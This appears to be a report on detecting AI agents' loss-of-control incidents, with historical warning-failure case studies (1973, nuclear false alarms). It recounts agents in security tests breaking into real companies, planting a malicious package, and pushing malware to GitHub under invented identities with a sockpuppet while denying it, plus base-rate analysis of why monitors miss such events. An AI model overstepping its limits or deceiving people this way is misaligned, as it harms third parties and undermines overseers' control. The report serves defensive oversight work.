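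OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and false alarms would make up a smaller share of alerts in this incident than in a normal week. If 1,200 of 20,000 agents are on the message board, a monitor that flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 1,080 true alerts and 188 false ones, so about 85% of its alerts are real. In a week when nothing is wrong, the same monitor produces 200 alerts for 20,000 agents, all false. The false-alarm rate might be higher than 1% in a hacking test, because agents that stay within the rules also write about exploits and stolen credentials.

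Finally, a page is only useful if somebody acts on it. A day's warning would have been enough under the 30-minute rule if responders had understood the page, but on June 27 they had two weeks' warning and roughly the right diagnosis, and the break-in still happened. OpenAI could make the claim convincing by running the monitor, without the improvements it made in hindsight, on all its tests from April to July and publishing the date of the first page and the number of false pages before it.

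## Unauthorized actions found only by looking back: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. There had been at least four cases, the earliest in January. On July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent in one of its tests had been trying to get malicious code into a public software project.

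### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) is the first account of the search. Anthropic gathered the evaluation runs (each one an AI agent's attempt at a test task, with its log) in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. There were 141,006, far too many for people to read quickly, so Anthropic had AI agents search them.

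The review began on Thursday, July 23. Staff found runs that day in which Claude might have been online, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By Friday they had identified three incidents, involving six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. It attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
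- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to get into a security company's systems.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

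All six runs used tests from Irregular, a company that builds security exercises for AI developers. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models had no sandbox to break out of, and Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behavior. The incidents still fit this report's definition of a loss-of-control event, because nobody had authorized attacks on real companies and the operators did not know about them.

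Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's security systems did remove the package within about an hour, but they detected it as malware, and nothing about it led anyone back to a test at Anthropic.

The evidence was in Anthropic's logs for about three months before anyone searched for it, and finding it then took a day. Before July, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers check a random 1% of runs and recognize every bad one they see, their chance of finding at least one of six bad runs is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. A 10% sample raises the chance to 47%, and they would have to review 39%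 of all runs to reach 95%.

Anthropic's full search in July missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. The incident had gone unnoticed for six to eight months and brought the total to seven runs. The model had tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. A log entry showing that an agent has asked to stop but is still running would be an easy indicator to monitor.

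Anthropic's discovery also helped OpenAI learn of a similar incident. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and on July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website during its tests, again because a fictional target shared a real site's name (OpenAI, 2026).

### The AI Security Institute's alert

In AISI's case, an alert did go off, though nobody had designed it for the purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do at their best.

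In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that the institute had not authorized. It counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Some accounts, including IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), give a total of 17. IST's paper attributes 15 of those to Mythos 5, but OpenAI's statement confirms the institute's figure of 19.

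In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task. The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), includes a timeline of the episode that covers 34.5 hours. The agent emailed the project's maintainers under invented identities and set up a second account to vouch for the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and someone warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this and used its second account to support the denial. The maintainer refused the code.

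Outsiders probably recognized the attack before the institute did, since the agent was still running and arguing with them after the warning. But they took the agent for a dishonest contributor and had no way of knowing that a government laboratory was running it, so they could not tell the people who could switch it off.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed code change. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute responded much faster than OpenAI did to its June alert, perhaps partly because data leaving through an anonymity network is harder to dismiss than a port sweep, which looks like normal activity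 in a hacking test.

Still, the alert came as much as three days after the activity began, and only because the agent happened to use Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that met no restrictions might never have triggered it. The alert also didn't show the extent of the problem, which the institute established over the following hours and days by searching all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading.

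AISI also had an earlier warning. In a previous test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt also triggered a security alert, as AISI described in a post on cheating, but caused no damage. AISI now acknowledges that it did not revisit its decision to allow open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It paused its highest-risk tests after the July incident and resumed most testing around the start of October with real-time monitoring in place, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

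### How many alerts would be true

Both organizations have adopted live monitoring, the obvious remedy. How well it works depends on how many false alarms it produces, and Anthropic's count provides a real base rate for estimating that number.

The formula given earlier combines the base rate b, the share h of real events that a monitor flags, and the share f of harmless runs that it flags by mistake:

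share of alerts that are true = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so b is about 1 in 23,500. A monitor that catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 6 true alerts and 141 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts would be true. For half of them to be true, the monitor would have to produce as many true alerts as false alarms. That requires f = h × b / (1 − b) = 0.99 × 6 / 141,000, so the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 24,000 of the runs that weren't bad.

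| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 6 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 6 | 30% |
| 1 in 24,000 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 1 in 214,000 | fewer than 1 | 6 | 90% |

A better hit rate would not help much. If a monitor caught only half the bad runs, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 2% of its alerts would be true instead of 4%, and a hit rate cannot exceed 100%. False-alarm rates have much more room to fall, but the easiest way to cut them is to make the monitor less sensitive, which risks missing bad runs. AISI's staff revised their monitor for cheating several times to reduce false positives, and they cautioned that it might miss some cases, so their counts were lower bounds.

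The required false-alarm rate applies to whole runs, so a monitor that judges each action separately must meet a much stricter rate per action. The Mythos 5 run at Anthropic contained almost 1,900 actions. Even if a run has only 1,000 actions, and errors are independent, a rate of 1 in 24,000 runs means about one false alarm in 24 million actions.

Screening in stages makes such rates more attainable. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. If a first stage passes on 1.9% of harmless runs, the second can wrongly flag 1 in 460 of those and the combined rate is still 1 in 24,000. The drawback is that either stage can miss a bad run.

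If only 4% of alerts are real, a review after the fact is still manageable, since one person spending half an hour on each could read all 147 flagged runs in about two weeks. The false alarms matter more on a live system, where someone has to judge each alert under time pressure. Having seen some 24 false alarms for every real event, that person will tend to assume that the next one is false too. Anthropic found a similar problem when human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

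Anthropic's new monitor for tests does not wait for that judgment. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would end one harmless run in 1,000. That does little harm in testing, but acting on a false alarm can do far more elsewhere, as with missile warnings.

The base rate at AISI was 10 in 122, or about 8%, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's. On AISI's runs, the same monitor would produce about ten true alerts and, on average, 0.1 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be true. The comparison is rough, since AISI counted lesser actions as well as break-ins, and agents with permission to use the internet would probably set off more false alarms. But the gap is so large that staff could reasonably give an alert a second look in one test and shut down the run immediately after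 an identical alert in another. Staff know before a run starts whether it has open internet access, disabled filters or a task that may be impossible, so they could set the response in advance.

### What a search of old records can show

The main advantage of Anthropic's review over a list of incidents is that it gives the number of runs searched, 141,006, which is needed to judge how common the six cases were. But the review covered only the runs Anthropic thought to include. The January incident was not among them because the company was wrong about which runs had internet access, so a better search of those runs would not have found it.

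The wider search has a similar limit. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it was poorly suited to finding, for example, an agent that quietly sabotaged work inside the company's own network. Anthropic found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", which doesn't rule out milder ones.

It is also hard to know what share of incidents the search caught, even of the kinds it looked for. It found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak reassurance, because a search that catches just 47% of incidents would still catch all four about one time in 20. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by planting several hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

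The July review was less reliable about causes than about numbers. Anthropic initially accepted the explanation in the models' written reasoning, that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. Responders who had relied on the first explanation might have fixed only the internet connection, much as OpenAI's staff repaired a software flaw on July 5 and restarted the tests.

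Monitors may make the same mistake. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, the new blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, but a monitor that reviews runs after they finish would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker signal.

All these figures come from Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred.

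Searches of public material cover more companies but can't show how often incidents happen, because the total number of agent sessions is unknown. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents that an AI agent searched, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide something.

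Of the 44 cases, 21 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may publish more, and a company that published nothing would have no cases in this count. The difference therefore does not show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models.

METR observes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because an agent that had erased its traces well would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

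The same problem affects *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which uses open-source intelligence, meaning publicly available information, to look for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The paper rightly points out that laboratory tests cannot detect a loss-of-control incident in real time. But public information can reveal an incident only after someone has noticed it and written about it, and in Anthropic's cases, the two victims the company reached had noticed nothing.

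METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those logs would be far more useful for estimating base rates if companies also published how many runs they searched, what they searched for, and how many planted cases the search missed.

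## October 1973: Israel saw the signs and did not expect war

Anyone who monitors AI agents must first decide which observations should raise an alert. Intelligence services have made similar decisions about enemy armies since the late 1940s, using a method called indications and warning. The surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 is one of the most studied warning failures. Israeli intelligence watched Egypt and Syria build up their forces, but until the morning of the attack it considered war unlikely. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the 19 days of fighting.

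### Lists of steps toward war

Analysts who use this method list the steps an enemy must or probably will take before attacking, then watch for them continuously. American agencies began making such lists about the Soviet Union in about 1948. Cynthia Grabo, who specialized in warning for the US government from 1949 until she retired, described the method in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shortened version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. After North Korea surprised Washington by invading the South in June 1950, the agencies set up a joint Watch Committee, which met at least once a week for 25 years (Grabo, 1987).

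To build a list, analysts first reason that any army has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and give the order to attack. They then add what they know of the particular army's doctrine and what it did in a recent crisis. A crisis that ended in fighting is the most useful, because otherwise nobody can be sure which steps were really preparations for war. The entries are specific, so a list may have a dozen items for separate steps in calling up troops instead of one for "mobilization of manpower".

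Grabo thought the lists had limits, and wrote that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". A country on the brink of a major war may take only a small fraction of the listed steps, and its opponents will see only some of those. The timing also varies. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, but in 1956 the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt.

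Somebody still has to judge what the items mean together. Grabo thought that a sudden, unusually large build-up of forces was often the best single clue to an enemy's intentions, because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. She also noticed that people who find war hard to believe come up with other explanations for a build-up, some quite implausible.

### What Israel saw, and how it explained it

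Israel needed early warning more than most countries because reservists made up most of its army. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), it assumed that it would get 48 hours of clear warning to call them up. The director of military intelligence, Eli Ze'ira, had assured the army that he could give enough notice. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found in its interim report that he had no grounds for this promise. The army had relied on his promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding off both Egypt and Syria without the reserves.

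Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields and paralyze its air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. This theory, which later became known as "the conception", rested on good information that had gone out of date. In 1972, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided on a limited war to take some land in Sinai, which did not require the long-range aircraft Israel was watching for.

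The evidence of an attack was plentiful:

- On September 25, King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was officially at war with Israel, flew in for a secret meeting, which Brookings' *Enigma* recounts. He warned Prime Minister Golda Meir of a planned attack.
- About a week before the war, Egypt called up four divisions of reservists for an exercise near the Suez Canal, which was then the front line.
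- By early October, Syria had 850 tanks in forward positions, compared with 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, compared with two in May.
- On the night of October 4, Israel intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria.

Analysts explained the Egyptian activity as an exercise and the Syrian activity as defensive. Egypt had held exercises called Tahrir near the canal every year since the late 1960s. Copple writes that this was partly to get Israeli intelligence used to a yearly surge of troops. The Egyptian press reported that this exercise would run from October 1 to October 7, and Egypt announced that it had sent 20,000 reservists home. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes other deceptions. A story planted in a Lebanese newspaper described Soviet equipment decaying at the canal, and Syria dug in its tanks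 as if it expected Israel to strike first.

The exercise did not explain why the Soviet families had left. This troubled Ze'ira, who had no good explanation for it, but he kept to his estimate. On October 5 his directorate sent out a review that listed many signs of an attack but, in paragraph 40, put the probability of war at "low". By that time, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The leaders who received the review did not know this, and they had no second opinion because no other body in Israel evaluated intelligence.

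Some of the leaders were also reassured by the absence of warnings. Uri Bar-Joseph, whose *The Watchman Fell Asleep* draws on formerly secret documents and interviews, argues that Meir and the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, felt safe because Israel could secretly listen in on Egypt, reportedly through devices on phone and cable lines buried outside Cairo. The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* recounts that Meir and Dayan were certain the devices would alert them to any Arab move and did not know that the devices were switched off.

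At about 4:30 on the morning of October 6, after the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service had met a highly placed source in London, Ze'ira reported that war would start at 18:00. It started at about 14:00, so Israel had nine and a half hours of warning instead of 48. The Agranat Commission thought that the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial mobilization at the beginning of that week and an extensive one on the morning of October 5 at the latest. Mobilizing on October 5 would still have given the reserves little more than a day.

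Despite the low estimate, Elazar put the regular army on high alert on October 5 and reinforced the front lines, according to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, a 2019 article from INSS, an Israeli research institute. But he and Dayan underestimated how hard it would be for the regular army to contain an attack before the reserves arrived.

### Why many signs can prove little

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears before a war than before an exercise. In odds, the rule is

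odds of war after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of war preparations that show the sign / share of exercises that show it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts put the chance of war at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Troops then move to the border, which happens in 90% of war preparations but also in 60% of exercises. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 19 and the chance of war to about 7%. Suppose the analysts instead see something that happens in 50% of war preparations and only 2% of exercises. The ratio is 25, and the chance of war rises from 5% to about 57%. The second sign is far more informative, even though it would be absent from half of all war preparations.

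Adding more signs helps only if each brings new information:

| What analysts see (invented figures) | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5% |
| One sign that is common in exercises | 7% |
| Ten such signs, independent of each other | 75% |
| Ten such signs that always occur together | 7% |
| One sign that is rare in exercises | 57% |

A large exercise brings troops, fuel, ammunition and bridging equipment to the front together, so an analyst who has seen the troops learns little from seeing the rest. Many of the signs Israel saw in Egypt were probably like this. The long list looked alarming, but an exercise would have produced much the same one. But an exercise in Egypt would not explain why the Soviet families were evacuated from Syria.

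Grabo recommends using this kind of reasoning, known as Bayes' theorem, to make analysts assess each item and give enough weight to those of "high diagnostic value". It is a good discipline, but analysts who assess the items one at a time may count the same exercise many times. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which analyzes the choice between raising an alert and waiting for more evidence, allows for correlated signals.

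The conception lowered the starting figure in this calculation. If analysts begin at 0.5% instead of 5%, the sign with a ratio of 25 raises the chance of war only to about 11%. A starting figure that low may be reasonable when good evidence supports it, but Israel's was based on an Egyptian strategy that Sadat had dropped.

The same formula applies to silence. If the listening devices would have caught 80% of war preparations and never gave a false report, hearing nothing would cut the chance of war from 5% to about 1%. If the devices were switched off, hearing nothing would provide no evidence, and the chance would still be 5%. Leaders who thought the devices were on when they were off would underestimate the chance of war by a factor of five.

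A low probability can still justify action. Grabo thinks that even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet. If a surprise attack would harm Israel 30 times as much as a mobilization that prevented the surprise (again an invented figure), mobilizing is worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above about 3%. But a government that mobilizes every time the chance reaches 7% will mobilize for nothing about 13 times out of 14.

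### The false alarm in the spring

Israel had already mobilized once that year, in the spring, in response to an earlier Arab build-up. Its commanders rated the danger of war higher then than they would in October, but no war came. Any large mobilization is expensive, and Israel's was especially so because it took soldiers out of their civilian jobs.

Ze'ira's directorate had also rated war unlikely in the spring, and when no war came, it looked reliable. In early October its head of research, Arie Shalev, reminded Meir that it had been right in May. Elazar's standing suffered. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) reports that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he could not sway his colleagues when he was right. Betts cites a personal communication from another scholar, Michael Handel. This is fairly thin evidence, but it fits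 what Shalev told Meir.

Grabo gives a similar example from 1940. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so warnings that had been accurate when issued came to look false. When the attack came on May 10, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces.

The spring alarm should have counted for something in October, because it showed that a large build-up could end without war and so was somewhat weaker evidence of war. If the share of harmless build-ups that show a given sign rises from 60% to 75%, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the chance of war after seeing the sign falls only slightly, from about 7% to about 6%. This reduction applies only to signs that were also present in the spring, so in October it was most useful to look at what had changed since May, such as the additional tanks, the 29 additional missile batteries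 and the departing families.

Israel also could not be sure that the spring mobilization was wasted. As Shlaim pointed out in 1976, an attacker who sees the other side mobilize may call off the attack, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. A record of past alarms will therefore understate how good the warnings were.

### Can warning prevent surprise?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which framed this debate, argued that the United States had plenty of signals of the Japanese attack in 1941, but that they were hard to pick out from the noise, the irrelevant or contradictory information around them. In her account, the signals look obvious only in hindsight. Shlaim similarly thought the Agranat Commission had dwelt on the signs that proved right and paid too little attention to the many that pointed the other way.

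American intelligence didn't expect the war either. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes its own post-mortem, which called the analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". The faults of one Israeli directorate therefore can't fully explain the failure.

Betts argued that no reorganization will eliminate such failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and reforms wear off. The usual remedies also create new problems. One remedy is to assume the worst case, but Grabo objects that an intelligence service that always did so would lose all credibility. Israel's later history supports Betts. The Agranat Commission called for more room for dissent, but Copple writes that 50 years later Israeli intelligence dismissed a report of Hamas's attack plan as "aspirational" and was surprised by the attack in October 2023.

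Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, studied intelligence successes as well as failures and reached a more hopeful conclusion. He found that attacks fail when intelligence services obtain precise information about them and leaders are willing to act on it, and that better analysis and more imagination matter less. He argues that before Pearl Harbor the United States had collected too little specific intelligence for there to be a clear signal hidden in the noise. His book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets from 1987 to 2012.

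The 227 cases are good evidence that surprise is often avoidable, although some of the plots may have failed for other reasons, such as a faulty bomb. They do not refute Betts, who claimed only that some failures will always occur. Burkett (2017), a CIA historian who reviewed Dahl's book, raises a more serious objection. When leaders reject a warning, Burkett writes, Dahl blames the intelligence service for not being clear or specific enough. If a warning counts as specific enough only when it persuades somebody, Dahl's theory is very hard to disprove.

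The events of 1973 support Dahl's view of what persuades people. Weeks of general signs did not persuade Israel's leaders, but one specific report did, and Meir ordered a full mobilization that morning. The report came 38 hours too late for the plan, which shows the weakness of waiting for one. Copple concludes that armies should make plans they can carry out on ambiguous warning. That seems right wherever the response takes longer than the time left once clear signs appear. In February 2022, for example, Russia set up field hospitals near Ukraine, a strong sign of war, only days before it invaded.

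Grabo rejects the idea that failure is inevitable. She believes that before every warning failure, somebody was right but never got a proper hearing, as happened to the five analysts of October 5. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes grading warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. By that standard, Elazar's alert was a partial success, because the regular army was on alert when the attack came.

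### Exercises and AI tests

Staff can explain away an AI agent's behavior as part of a hacking test, much as Israel explained away Egyptian troops at the border as part of an exercise. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff traced a port sweep to a hacking test and let the test continue. The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Pearl Harbor, where radar operators reported a group of aircraft about an hour before the attack. The officer on duty told them it was a flight of American bombers and did not radio the planes to check.

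The most useful indicators are therefore those the harmless explanation does not cover, such as activity outside the assigned target in a hacking test. Shlaim's first safeguard against surprise is to state assumptions explicitly, so that people notice when new evidence contradicts them. A developer could do this by writing down what a test should and should not cause before it starts, because after an alert it is tempting to stretch the harmless explanation to cover what happened.

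AI developers have less excuse than Israel did for accepting a harmless explanation. They own the computers and can read the logs, whereas Israel could not inspect Egypt's orders. Pausing a test is also far less disruptive than mobilizing an army, so a developer can justify acting on a much lower probability of a loss of control.

Grabo's lists work because an army has to do certain things before it attacks, and most of them are slow and hard to hide. The comparison fails on this point because an AI agent may need only one software flaw and a few commands, and no leadership has to decide on a breakout beforehand. Analysts watching AI also have no equivalent of military doctrine to study and very few past events to learn from. Grabo warned that China's intervention in Korea in 1950 was not an absolute guide to what China would do later, and AI models change much faster than armies.

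A few entries still follow from logic. A system that copies its own weights has to read the files, send them somewhere and find a machine that can run them. IST has adapted the method to AI, but any such list will probably have larger gaps than the lists for the Soviet army did. The absence of the listed signs should therefore reassure a developer only to the extent that a real event would have produced them, and for AI nobody yet knows how often it would.

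## False missile alarms, 1979 to 1983

In 1973, Israel explained away weeks of warning signs. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes to judge an alarm, and every alarm of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union has been false. In November 1979 and June 1980, American screens falsely showed Soviet missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American launches.

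US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The data went to NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, which judged whether an attack was under way. NORAD sent its results to command centers at the Pentagon, at the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland, and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine could have taken much less.

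When data are doubtful, the four centers hold a conference call at one of three levels. Duty officers handle the first, the missile display conference. The second, the threat assessment conference, brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and begins measures to protect American forces. The third, the missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

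On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Maryland center showed a massive Soviet strike on American forces and command posts. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start shortly before 9 a.m. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports 1,400 missiles.

The simulated missiles came from test software, and its data had somehow reached the live screens. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

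Officers resolved the alarm by checking the raw satellite data and calling the radar sites. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected an attack. The checks took about six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. That is short compared with a 30-minute missile flight, but an older American radar network gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines near the coast.

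By then, crews at the underground missile sites had received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters had taken off. The president's airborne command post had also taken off, without him on board. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

In a well-known story, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report some 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. The archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 9, but that day's alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., so the calls may have come on another night.

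A good simulation looks like a real attack, so the pattern on the screens gave officers no reason for doubt. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, their reason for doubt was that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time.

Test data entered the live system as real twice more, on March 5 and 6, 1980, and staff recognized the error at once both times. The second case went smoothly, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), because NORAD had told everyone about the test 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights and kept a voice line open, and because a general was watching. AI developers could announce hacking tests to their security staff in the same way. But an announced test also gives staff an easy but wrong explanation for a real event, as it did at OpenAI on June 27, 2026.

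### June 1980: a chip that typed twos

The next alarm looked much less like an attack and lasted much longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the early morning of June 3 from official records, which disagree in places.

| Minutes after the first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
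| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
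| 29 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference ends |

In between, SAC's screen cleared for a while and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft.

The officers had good reason to disbelieve the screens because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command centers saw different attacks. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, states that the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the boards showing the false numbers also showed the sensor readings.

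It is therefore odd that the alarm went on for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous", with some justification, since NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier. The officers had checklists for an attack, but apparently none for data that everyone distrusted. The conference was meant to get senior officers' opinion, but calling it also triggered protective measures, including the launch of an aircraft.

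The fault was in a message that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and a failing 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Podvig points out that stray twos don't explain every reading, such as the 9,000 missiles that one screen had shown for a few seconds on May 28. Brown also told Carter that engineers had not been able to make the circuit fail again in tests.

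On June 6, the error recurred while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. NORAD rejected the data in under four minutes, but SAC still sent its crews to start their engines and stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

### September 1983: five launches over Montana

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow and a red screen displayed the word "launch". Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview from 30 years later, he recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches.

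The Soviet Union had built the new satellites to extend its warning time from the 15 minutes or so that radars could give to perhaps 30. Petrov told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), his main reason was that he expected an American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and radar operators told him they had seen nothing.

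Radar had not detected any missiles, but at first this was only weak evidence of a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, radar would have picked them up only some minutes later. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. He was sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

Petrov was right that five missiles were too few for a real attack, but his argument depended on the count being low. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the satellites had reported hundreds. On June 3, 1980, the count on SAC's screen rose from two missiles to 200 in 18 seconds, so the same argument would have justified dismissing the alarm at first but not after the count rose.

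The Soviet alarm seems to have prompted fewer military preparations than the American ones. The warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, since Petrov recalled officers there calling him for information, but the published accounts do not describe any forces moving. Even if Petrov had confirmed the attack, several higher command centers would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. The BBC's claim that his confirmation would almost certainly have led to retaliation is therefore doubtful.

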